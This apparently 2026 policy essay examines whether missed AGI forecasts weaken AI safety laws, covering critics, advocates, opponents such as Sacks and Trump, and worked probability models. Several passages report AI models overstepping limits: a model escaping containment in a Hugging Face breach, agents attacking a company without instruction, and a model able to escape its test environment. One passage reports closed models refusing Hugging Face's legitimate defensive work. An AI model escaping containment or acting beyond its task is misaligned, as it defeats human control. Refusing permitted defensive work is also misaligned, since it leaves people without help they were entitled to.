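The last step, from lost support to a weaker law, can happen without a vote. The Illinois audit duty, for example, begins in January 2028. If 2027 passes uneventfully, officials there will be setting up a new audit system just as mockery of the 2027 forecasts peaks. A governor who wanted to avoid a fight over repeal could leave the responsible office short of staff. Repealing the duty, however, would require a majority, and embarrassment over a forecast may not be enough to produce one. Both outcomes have precedents, since some laws have outlasted the emergencies behind them and officials have quietly stopped applying others.

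### The charge that the forecasts helped the companies

Some of the damage may come before any date passes. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but accelerated it instead. He says their warnings gave the AI companies free publicity, helped make them rich and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He thinks this helps explain why Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, turned on Anthropic when Amodei resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. OpenAI then signed what Marcus considers a weak contract full of loopholes. He also argues that present problems such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography got too little attention, and he fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when true AGI arrives.

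The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise treats the promise of AGI as central to the companies' pitch to investors. But the companies made that promise themselves and had paying customers, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings added. Marcus doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the companies' own promises and products.

His complaint deserves attention partly because he does not oppose regulation. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety and says that even 10 to 20 years would not be much time. But some of his evidence has dated quickly. In the summer of 2025, he wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any domain in which language models truly act without human intervention, and the Hugging Face breach came a year later. A legislature that relied on his assessment in 2025 would also have relied on a disputed view of what AI could do.

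### Why a contested forecast makes a poor foundation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing restrictive laws on such forecasts, whether or not the date has passed. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue against choosing AI policy by estimating the chance of each outcome, multiplying it by how good or bad that outcome would be, and recommending the policy with the best total. This works for car insurers, who have records of past accidents, and for poker players, who can calculate the odds from the deck. For catastrophic AI risk, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, there is neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

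Suppose a hypothetical Model Audit Act costs developers $100 million a year and would prevent $1 billion in damage if AGI arrived that year, but would otherwise do nothing. A legislator who puts the chance of AGI that year at 50 percent expects $500 million in benefits and votes for the Act. A colleague who disagrees with her only about the forecast, putting the chance at 5 percent, expects $50 million and votes against it. If the year passes without AGI and the first legislator lowers her estimate for the next year to 5 percent, she should turn against the Act too. If the audits also prevented $150 million a year in damage from hacking by existing models, the Act would be worth its cost even to someone who thinks AGI impossible, and a missed date would give neither legislator a reason to repeal it.

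Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state, in a liberal democracy, should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They saw this objection in the fight over California's vetoed SB 1047. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests. Others were scholars and advocates of progress who, in their experience, mostly thought the government was exceeding its authority on grounds that would convince only people who already shared the bill's premises. If that is accurate, justifying a law by AGI can reduce support for it from the day it is introduced, and a missed date would give critics one more reason for a view they already held.

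Mueller goes further. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) calls an omnipotent AGI a myth that diverts attention from the tangible risks of specific applications, and warns that fear of it can lead to overregulation and central control of the digital economy. The subtitle of his later journal article, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Mueller's argument is a weaker basis for policy than the argument from legitimacy, because it replaces one contested forecast with another. It would fail if AGI arrived, while Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that the state had owed its citizens a better justification.

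### Justifications that need no date

These critics largely agree that the remedy is to defend a law on grounds that will still hold if AGI doesn't come. One way is to point to what existing systems do. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares AI safety to the case of the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design advanced faster than its safety and led to changes in how companies built cars. People could see the problem without a theory of future cars. He values preparation for future harms but wants it based on a realistic assessment of present technology. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell, an online journal of reviews, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Industry can attack those laws too, so how they have fared is a separate question.

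The other way is to choose measures that would help under any forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies. Their list includes transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on AI risks. They reject licences for building powerful models and bans on openly released ones because these measures, though they might help contain a superintelligence, would concentrate power and leave society with a single line of defence. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add auditing to the measures that both sides of the debate support.

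The main duties in the California and Illinois laws resemble this list, which comes from two of the best-known critics of AGI-based policy. Sanders's data center moratorium differs because it would restrict everyone to prevent harms that may not occur.

People with very different expectations support the same approach. LawAI, a legal research group, sees a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years but is deeply uncertain about what it will be like, so it concludes that governments should build capacities that would be useful in a broad range of scenarios. The critique *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's central premise but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences more urgent.

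However, a demand for present evidence can block any law about a disaster that has not happened yet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California, who opposed SB 1047 because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties. Such evidence would exist only after the casualties the law was meant to prevent. A test that shows a model can help someone make a weapon is a better standard, because it provides evidence of a present capability without requiring that anyone has been harmed.

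Advocates would also give up some urgency. The safety writer who looked for failed predictions recommended stressing uncertainty and supporting policies that would work if dangerous AI came by 2027, while admitting that it might take much longer. A reader objected that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action, and that overconfidence damages credibility mainly with technical experts. A legislature that passed only "no regret" measures would leave out licences and pauses, which some people who expect AGI within a year or two consider the most important measures.

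## The case for legislating on short forecasts

Supporters of urgent legislation can admit that a failed forecast would embarrass them and still think waiting is riskier, because the forecast may be right. If a legislature waits until after a catastrophe to require audits, it is too late to prevent that catastrophe, whereas it can repeal a requirement it adopted too early.

Geoffrey Hinton took this case to Congress in September 2026. Senator Sanders had called a private bipartisan briefing for 16 September, and Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) listed the other speakers as the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*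 (2026). He said researchers once expected superintelligence in 30 to 50 years and many now expect it in only a few. He also said AI was already designing better AI, and that this would get out of control unless people slowed it down.

Hinton's year is a deadline for Congress rather than a forecast of when AGI will arrive. If nothing dramatic has happened by the autumn of 2027, opponents may still count the deadline as a failed prediction, much as Mueller's group did with the 2023 pause letter.

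### Offices take years to build

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) explains the reasoning behind LawAI's call to prepare for a broad range of AI futures. Winter and Bullock argue that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and write powers that are both flexible and lawful. If it waits until the risks are unmistakable, they argue, it will probably be too late to respond proportionately. For example, if an office able to test frontier models takes three years to set up, the government would have to start by 2029 to be ready for AGI in 2032, but nobody in 2029 would know that AGI was three years away.

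They also expect an unprepared government to regulate badly. Once people realise that AI is about to transform society, officials without expertise might impose harsh rules that hurt the industry and do little for the public. Bullock (2026) adds that AI companies might therefore prefer a government that can act in a competent, targeted way. On this view, early legislation partly protects against overregulation, an argument that may appeal to people who don't share Hinton's fears.

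Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, a 5 percent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify its cost a thousand times over. One problem with this argument is that its conclusion hardly depends on the probability. By the same reasoning, a 0.5 percent chance would justify the cost a hundred times over, and so might a guess about any other sufficiently large catastrophe. Winter and Bullock limit this problem by applying the argument only to measures that cost taxpayers money but barely slow innovation, such as reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and better hiring. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" list, these measures don't include pauses, and Winter and Bullock consider a moratorium on data centers bad policy.

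Winter and Bullock concede that their measures would be mostly redundant if progress stalled and transformative AI were clearly not coming. An office with little to do is an easy target for budget cuts. Measures that require little of companies can also be abandoned. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers of the most advanced systems report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

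Early laws can also get the details wrong. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions.

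LawAI also suggests passing a law now but delaying its duties until AI can automate compliance cheaply. Its example is a law that restricts exports of risky models. The duties would begin once a system could tell which models the law covers, with error rates of at most 1 percent and at a price of no more than $10,000 a check. A legislature could then commit to regulating without guessing when AGI will arrive. But an official would have to declare that such a system exists, and LawAI admits that an administration opposed to regulation could delay the declaration well beyond what legislators intended.

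### How long the opening lasts

A policy window is a short period in which a legislature is unusually willing to act on an issue. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the window for AI was open "for now" and urged Congress to pass a law before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026). He thought waiting too long was riskier than taking an imperfect first step. He also endorsed four California bills that he said "can protect people now". OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, and he attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI has an interest in how such laws turn out, but it was asking for rules that would legally bind it.

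Lehane's essay describes two deadlines for legislating. AI may outgrow the institutions that are supposed to govern it, and politicians may lose interest. If progress stalls, governments will have more time to prepare for AGI but probably less desire to do so. So even someone who doubts the 2027 forecasts has a reason to legislate while others believe them.

In September, Semafor reported a growing behind-the-scenes consensus for a bipartisan Senate bill. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that the process might not be quick. NDTV Profit reported that substantive AI regulation was still stalled in the Senate when the House left for its midterm recess.

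Federal laws are hard to pass. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, and warn that a broad preemption of state AI laws would therefore be unlikely to be reversed. The same gridlock would help a federal safety law survive if AGI didn't arrive when forecast, since opponents would need to get a repeal through Congress. But gridlock would not protect the law's budget or make officials enforce it, and it would make mistakes in the law harder to correct.

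But openings for AI policy may be less rare than this suggests. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described one in 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its writer recalled a similar moment in spring 2023 and thought the new one would last longer, though he admitted this might be wishful thinking. In 2026, the head of a think tank wrote in *The current bottleneck is political will not research* that Anthropic's Fable 5 model had opened "a brief window of attention". Counting Lehane's, that makes four in less than four years. A legislature that misses one may not have to wait long for the next, although none of the first three produced a federal law on frontier AI.

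Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expects the largest opening to come later. He thinks the Congress that begins in January 2027, after large Democratic gains, could probably find the 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster on an AI bill. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he considers much harder. In the meantime, he suggests that Congress:

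- pass measures that both parties already support, such as protection against the theft of AI models;
- put money for the federal AI testing centre into bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill;
- question nominees for AI-related posts, and reject those whose views are far from the Senate's;
- hold hearings at which company staff must answer under oath.

Wiblin doesn't think these steps would be enough, since he believes AI could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. He guesses that stronger rules will require another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach. Willingness to act could then be 10 or 100 times greater, so he wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. He also expects the debate after such an incident to be angrier, and the typical legislator taking part to know less about AI.

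If Wiblin is right, supporters have less reason to accept a weak law just because it can pass now. But his plan relies on an incident that is frightening enough to change votes yet mild enough to leave time for legislation. And although a bill can be prepared in advance without a vote, a government can't hire and train investigators in the week after a disaster. At an August event on the recent breaches, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting and government response capabilities "in place before the next major incident".

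### What a temporary law can achieve

A law can do good even if it doesn't last. Suppose a Model Audit Act takes effect in 2026 and the legislature repeals it in 2029. If an auditor finds in 2027 that a model can easily escape its test environment and the developer fixes the problem, the repeal doesn't undo the fix. The state will also have three years of audit reports, and some developers may keep their auditors.

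This works only if the duties begin before support fades. Illinois's audit requirement starts in January 2028, so a repeal that month could come before any audits were done. A sponsor who expects public support to fall after 2027 should want early start dates, even though they leave companies and officials less time to prepare.

### Whether the case needs a near date

Some of the best-known advocates of AI safety deny that their case depends on AGI being close. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, it would still be a huge deal and many people should be working on it.

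Russell already held this position in 2019, so he did not adopt it to escape a failed forecast. As TIME recounts, his book *Human Compatible*, published that year, imagines an alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. The reply is absurd because a sensible planet would start preparing at once, even with decades to go. Most of the people Obsolete interviewed in late 2025 said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the previous year, but they still favoured stronger regulation.

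An uneventful 2027 would barely weaken this argument. To reject it, an opponent would have to show that AGI is very unlikely for decades, that it would be safe, or that early preparation wouldn't help. But the argument also justifies weaker measures. If AGI may be 30 years away, a government has good reason to fund research, hire experts and collect incident reports, but much less reason to stop data center construction this year. To justify a pause or an emergency order, supporters still need either a short forecast or a danger in existing systems.

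Campaign messages in November 2026 matched Russell's claim only in part. Common Dreams collected several after Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity's actions "over the next year" would have great consequences. Representative Yassamin Ansari said that regulation "can't wait until 2027" and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Its article also repeated Hinton's "maybe a year". Bernie Sanders gave no date but asked whether people should not do everything they can to prevent a loss of control that leading scientists fear. In September, his Senate office had similarly defended the proposed ban by citing recent events, including the use of AI to create new viruses.

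Ansari's 2027, like Hinton's year, is a deadline for Congress to act, but voters who hear it will reasonably expect something bad to happen if Congress misses it. Toner's "sometime in the next 30 years" would be safer to repeat in 2028, but it is unlikely to get Congress to take up a bill sooner. It also wouldn't persuade people who see no risk of superintelligence, such as the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quotes. She considers "technofascists" the real danger.

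### A worked example

An advocate may therefore have to choose between a campaign that is more likely to pass a law and one whose law, if passed, is more likely to last. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on.

Suppose that an urgent campaign, built on AGI by 2027, has a 0.5 chance of passing a law. A campaign built on present capabilities has a 0.3 chance of passing the same law. If AGI comes early, whichever law has passed is still in force. If AGI comes late, the urgent campaign's law survives until then with probability 0.5, because the missed date hurts it, and the other law survives with probability 0.9. Let *p* be the chance that AGI comes early. The chance of having a law in force when AGI arrives is then:

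- Urgent campaign: 0.5*p* + (0.5 × 0.5)(1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.25*p*
- Present-capability campaign: 0.3*p* + (0.3 × 0.9)(1 − *p*) = 0.27 + 0.03*p*

The urgent campaign does better when 0.25 + 0.25*p* > 0.27 + 0.03*p*, so *p* must exceed about 9 percent. If the urgent law's chance of surviving a late AGI is only 0.3, the urgent campaign's total becomes 0.15 + 0.35*p*, and *p* must exceed 37.5 percent.

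This comparison leaves out the harm that a repealed law can do to the next attempt. Suppose that if AGI comes late, a legislature with no law in force gets one more chance to pass one, and that it succeeds with probability 0.3 if it passed no law the first time but only 0.1 if it passed one and repealed it. If AGI comes late, the probability of ending up with a law in force is then 0.25 + (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.425 for the urgent campaign and 0.27 + (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.03 × 0.1) = 0.483 for the other. The urgent campaign keeps its advantage of 0.2 if AGI comes early. It therefore does better overall when 0.2*p* > 0.058(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above about 22 percent.

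| Urgent law's chance of surviving late AGI | Break-even chance of early AGI | Break-even if a repealed law hurts the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 37.5% | 43% |

In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Someone who accepts that range would choose the urgent campaign in the top row. In the bottom row, the choice depends on where in the range the true figure lies. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent would prefer the present-capability campaign in all four cases.

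The result also depends on counting only whether a law exists when AGI arrives. Suppose an advocate instead counts years of protection, AGI arrives ten years after the law passes, and any repeal comes after three. If its law has a 0.5 chance of surviving, the urgent campaign yields an average of 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3) = 3.25 years of law. The other campaign yields 0.3 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3) = 2.79 years. On this measure, the urgent campaign is better even for someone certain that the forecast is wrong, provided that a repeal does not hurt later laws.

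The least certain input is how much a missed date would reduce a law's chance of survival. In the simple version without a second attempt, the urgent campaign does better at every value of *p* if its law has more than a 54 percent chance of surviving late AGI, because 0.5 × 0.54 equals the other campaign's 0.27. Its supporters can try to raise that chance by making the urgent case in public while keeping the date out of the statute.

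## How opponents of regulation have used missed AGI dates

In August 2025, opponents of AI safety laws began arguing that forecasts of AGI by 2027 had already failed and that lawmakers should stop relying on them. They reason that licensing rules and limits on computing power cost money as soon as they take effect, while the danger used to justify them is only a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, they argue, companies and their customers will have paid for nothing, and revising it won't bring back start-ups that the rules kept out of the market.

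City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, made this case against *AI 2027*, which it called a "marketing project" for a heavy-handed regulatory agenda. It argued that AI progress was already slowing, as progress in physics, antibiotics and railroads did once people had made the easier discoveries. It also borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's argument that if each unsolved task needs ten times as much computing power as the one before, AI would master only one new task a year even if computing power grew tenfold every year.

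City Journal took its cost estimates from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who put the cost of complying with existing AI regulation at between $4 billion and $177 billion. The top of that range is 44 times the bottom, so the costs are also uncertain. Rinehart also found that one federal reporting rule might take a business up to 1,140 hours. This appears to be the abandoned Biden rule that Winter and Bullock estimated would have required about five companies to send an occasional email. Even at 1,140 hours each, five companies would spend 5,700 hours in total, roughly a year's work for three people. But Rinehart's estimates leave out City Journal's main concern, restrictions on AI research, which could cost far more.

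City Journal countered the forecast in *AI 2027* with its own forecast that progress would slow, but it did not claim that a predicted date had passed. Events since then have not supported its forecast. In October 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the historical rate.

### GPT-5 and the first declarations of failure

GPT-5 fell short of expectations that OpenAI itself had raised. In January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). He later said that GPT-5 felt like a PhD-level expert in every topic and had made him feel "useless relative to the AI", according to Obsolete. The model came out in August with a string of bugs. OpenAI also cut off access to all its older models without warning, then quickly reversed the decision.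 GPT-5 achieved record benchmark scores, but many people found it a step backward in daily use.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, wrote on X on 9 August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios reported on the post in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), and the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted it as *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks rejected the prediction of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. He wrote that the leading models instead had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

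Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks did not call for the repeal of any law in his post. He praised the competition among five American companies and hoped that more of them would release open-source models. He thought the most likely AI dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that turned safety work into censorship. On the podcast *Law, disrupted*, Krishnan later used Sacks's phrase "We let Silicon Valley cook" to describe the administration's policy.

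No famous AGI forecast had passed its predicted date by August 2025. *AI 2027* set its take-off in 2027, so it did not predict one in 2025. Co-author Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI that August was the end of 2029, according to the AI Futures Project, and co-author Lifland's had moved to 2033 in July. Kokotajlo told Obsolete that the posts by Sacks and Krishnan were "deranged and/or dishonest".

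That is too harsh on Sacks, since people can fairly mark down a forecast before its date if the expected signs don't appear. But one bad product launch can only do so much. Suppose a legislator gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 20 percent chance. She thinks a disappointing GPT-5 had a 40 percent chance of happening if AGI is that close and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. After the launch, her estimate should fall to:

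(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 11 percent

With these invented numbers, GPT-5 justifies cutting the estimate almost in half, but it is far from proving the forecast wrong. Krishnan's claim also depends on what "imminent" means, because GPT-5 was decent evidence against AGI within six months but very weak evidence against AGI within five years.

The policy debate may explain why Sacks and Krishnan made their argument in August better than the evidence does. Early that July, the Senate had voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the commentator Zvi recorded in *AI #123*, and California was about to pass SB 53. Opponents who waited until January 2028 to make the argument could not have used it in these debates. Sacks and Krishnan did not give this as their reason, however, and Altman's boasts had made August an obvious time to assess progress.

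Counting Altman's boasts against people who wanted to regulate his company is also odd. A Bloomberg Government opinion piece, *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, drew the opposite lesson from the same launch. It urged Congress to treat AI hype like any other claim that can move markets and make companies legally accountable for it. It added that if OpenAI was close to AGI, a company that could not manage a product launch was a poor choice to control it.

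### The reaction to the revised forecasts

Opponents of regulation got a second opportunity when Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, conceded in November 2025 that events were running behind its timeline. Marcus reported that Krishnan was angry at having been misled. Marcus, who wants stronger regulation, thought the revision undermined much more than the case for safety rules. He argued that all of national AI policy, and an economy rebuilding itself around AI at enormous expense, rested on the same mistaken belief that AGI was near.

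Marcus's point also applies to the administration, which is relying on a forecast when it builds data centers as fast as possible to beat China to superhuman AI. If AGI is decades away, both the audits and the rush to build are harder to justify.

The wider press covered the story in January 2026, after the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model in December. The Guardian's headline said that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and the Irish Examiner used a nearly identical headline. Inc. said the expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. Anyone who read only these headlines could conclude that his prediction of catastrophe had failed and that he had simply chosen a later date.

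Part of the apparent delay came from comparing different statistics. The AI Futures Project complained that the Washington Post had compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year, 2027, with his new median. This made the delay look like three years, but his median had moved two, from 2028 in April 2025 to 2030 in November. The project also complained that four newspapers had attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast on its website that used the assumptions of Lifland, whose median for AGI was about four years later. The project partly blamed itself because it had not displayed its earlier medians prominently.

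Sacks had meanwhile begun to attack the forecasters' motives. In November 2025, he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors had created public distrust of AI through a $1 billion campaign (Fortune, 2025). In January, he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). Neither argument depends on a failed forecast, because someone can believe that donors funded the alarm, or that China will win if America slows down, regardless of when AGI arrives.

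By April, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast dates closer again in its first-quarter update. In July, six of its researchers, including Kokotajlo, published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the proposal's main measures as slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and a wider spread of power across companies and countries. City Journal had accused the group of using its scenario to sell regulation, and the new proposal does include plenty of regulation. But 2040 is a policy target, and if opponents treat it as the project's latest prediction, they will repeat the mistake Mueller's group made with the 2023 pause letter.

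### How 2026 changed the argument

Soon after dismissing imminent AGI, the Trump administration came to see Anthropic's Mythos as a national security risk because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By early July, the government had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of Mythos and paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, PYMNTS reports in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*.

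Krishnan, who was leaving the White House, told the Financial Times on 3 July that there would still be no "FDA for AI". He now objected to bureaucracy, saying that an agency that required "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow AI progress. Later that month, on *Law, disrupted*, he supported a voluntary arrangement in which the government sees the most capable models a few days early so that it can protect power plants and banks from hackers.

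In the same interview he said that "we are riding this exponent", that models would keep getting better faster, and that the next 18 months to two years would be critical. In August 2025 he had called the belief in imminent AGI harmful. His later remarks do not strictly reverse that position, since AI can improve exponentially for two years and still fall short of AGI, but by July 2026 he too was describing a short, decisive period ending in 2028.

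Krishnan described the Hugging Face breach as perhaps one of the first cases of a model escaping containment, something "that people have long talked about". Hugging Face had asked the leading closed models for help with its defence, but they refused because the task looked like hacking, so it used a Chinese open model instead. Krishnan called the episode "a wonderful advertisement" for open models, and he wanted American ones to be available next time. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had cited the same breach to argue for mandatory incident reports.

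Some of Sacks's claims from August 2025 have held up better than others. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and needed constant prompting and checking. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents have since attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, although METR thought they were pursuing a goal that came from their test. His description of the market has held up better. Krishnan said in July that open models were very close to the best closed ones and that America's lead was small, so no company had left all the others behind.

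In August 2026, Sacks accused Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei rejected the charge that warnings from AI leaders had turned the public against AI, and blamed a decades-old distrust of companies and governments (quoted in Willison, 2026).

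President Trump entered the argument in September, after two new warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could kill everyone. Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'* quotes him as saying this could happen "by the end of the decade", while WLRN's version is "in a decade". The first deadline would pass in about 2030 and the second in 2036, so Coxon's critics could hold him to either date. Amodei then called for slower development in a 12 September essay. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July could be able to take over the entire internet.

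Two days later, Trump wrote that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) describes him as opposed to constraints on AI that might let China overtake America. Trump also phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang on stage in Los Angeles and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that he put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments. The week before, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

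Trump came closest to an argument from failed forecasts when he said that the people warning about AI had recently predicted the end of the world from climate change. "That HOAX never worked out for them," he wrote. The posts that these outlets quote mention no missed AGI date. Calling a prediction a hoax also accuses the forecaster of lying, not just of being wrong, and someone who believes that accusation will ignore a corrected date.

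Trump and City Journal also disagree about who would suffer from regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". City Journal had argued that compliance costs protect large companies from new competitors. Either could be right about a particular law, but the same law is unlikely to both protect Anthropic from new competitors and bankrupt it.

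In 2027, opponents of regulation may find it easier to argue from missed dates. Amodei's window of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September that year, and many people will remember only that he said AI might take over the internet.

### What legislatures did in the meantime

States passed more AI safety laws after August 2025 than before, which suggests that the declarations of failure did not turn their legislatures against such laws.

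| When | What opponents said | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | | US Senate votes 99–1 to strip the moratorium on state AI laws |
| August 2025 | Sacks and Krishnan declare the forecasts wrong | EU rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | | California enacts SB 53; Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their testing bill |
| Late 2025 | Krishnan reacts angrily to Kokotajlo's revision; Sacks attacks the donors | Trump signs an order to limit state AI regulation |
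| March 2026 | | New York enacts the final RAISE Act |
| Summer 2026 | Krishnan rules out an "FDA for AI"; Sacks attacks a "DMV for AI" | Illinois enacts SB 315; sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| September 2026 | Trump calls AI takeover a hoax | Sanders and Casar announce a ban on superintelligence |

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill is the most telling entry because Hawley, a Republican, co-sponsored it a month after a Republican White House had said that the idea of imminent AGI had been disproved. One of the bill's stated reasons was AI's advance toward human-level ability.

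The sequence can't show that the declarations had no effect. SB 53 was close to passage when Sacks posted, so he had only weeks to influence it. Without the declarations, the later state laws might have been stricter. The one clear step against state regulation after August is the December 2025 order. The American Conservative says Krishnan played a key role in writing it, and he defended it on *Law, disrupted* by arguing that start-ups should not have to satisfy 50 sets of rules. That objection would apply equally if AGI were a year away.

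A veto message or floor speech that cited a missed AGI date would be better evidence than these coincidences of timing. The best-known statements come from two advisers and a president, none of whom votes on bills. According to City Journal, the Democrats in Congress who opposed SB 1047, later joined by Nancy Pelosi, objected to the lack of evidence. They raised that objection long before anyone could say that a 2027 forecast had failed.

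Polls show that the AI industry is unpopular, but they offer only indirect evidence about whether missed AGI forecasts have reduced support for safety laws. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 percent of respondents said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate". Gallup and the Economist/YouGov each found that at least 71 percent opposed a data center in their area. But 77 percent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were worried about electricity prices, and people can oppose data centers for that reason without caring about audits of frontier models. PYMNTS mentions a finding by the research group Data Center Watch that most Americans support tough AI regulation, but gives neither the question nor the sample.

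The audience for warnings did not shrink. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. He thinks anger about data centers had prepared the public for Coxon's post. He also describes the "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a belief that spreads because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is little evidence that Coxon is right. The claim that the doomers have been refuted also gains force from repetition, so its popularity is little evidence that it is true.

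Some Republicans rejected Trump's view of the danger. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. WLRN reports that Cruz was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to revise a 2023 AI safety bill. According to unnamed sources in Politico, drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. House Speaker Mike Johnson said only that Congress could not rush AI legislation. However, Trump can veto a bill that most of Congress supports, so he does not need to persuade any of these legislators that the forecasts are false.

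## Whether a false alarm costs the next warning its audience

When opponents of regulation declare that an AGI forecast has failed, they are also telling people to ignore the next one. The false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, is a weaker response to a warning after earlier warnings did not come true. In laboratory experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. They reacted with less fear the second time.

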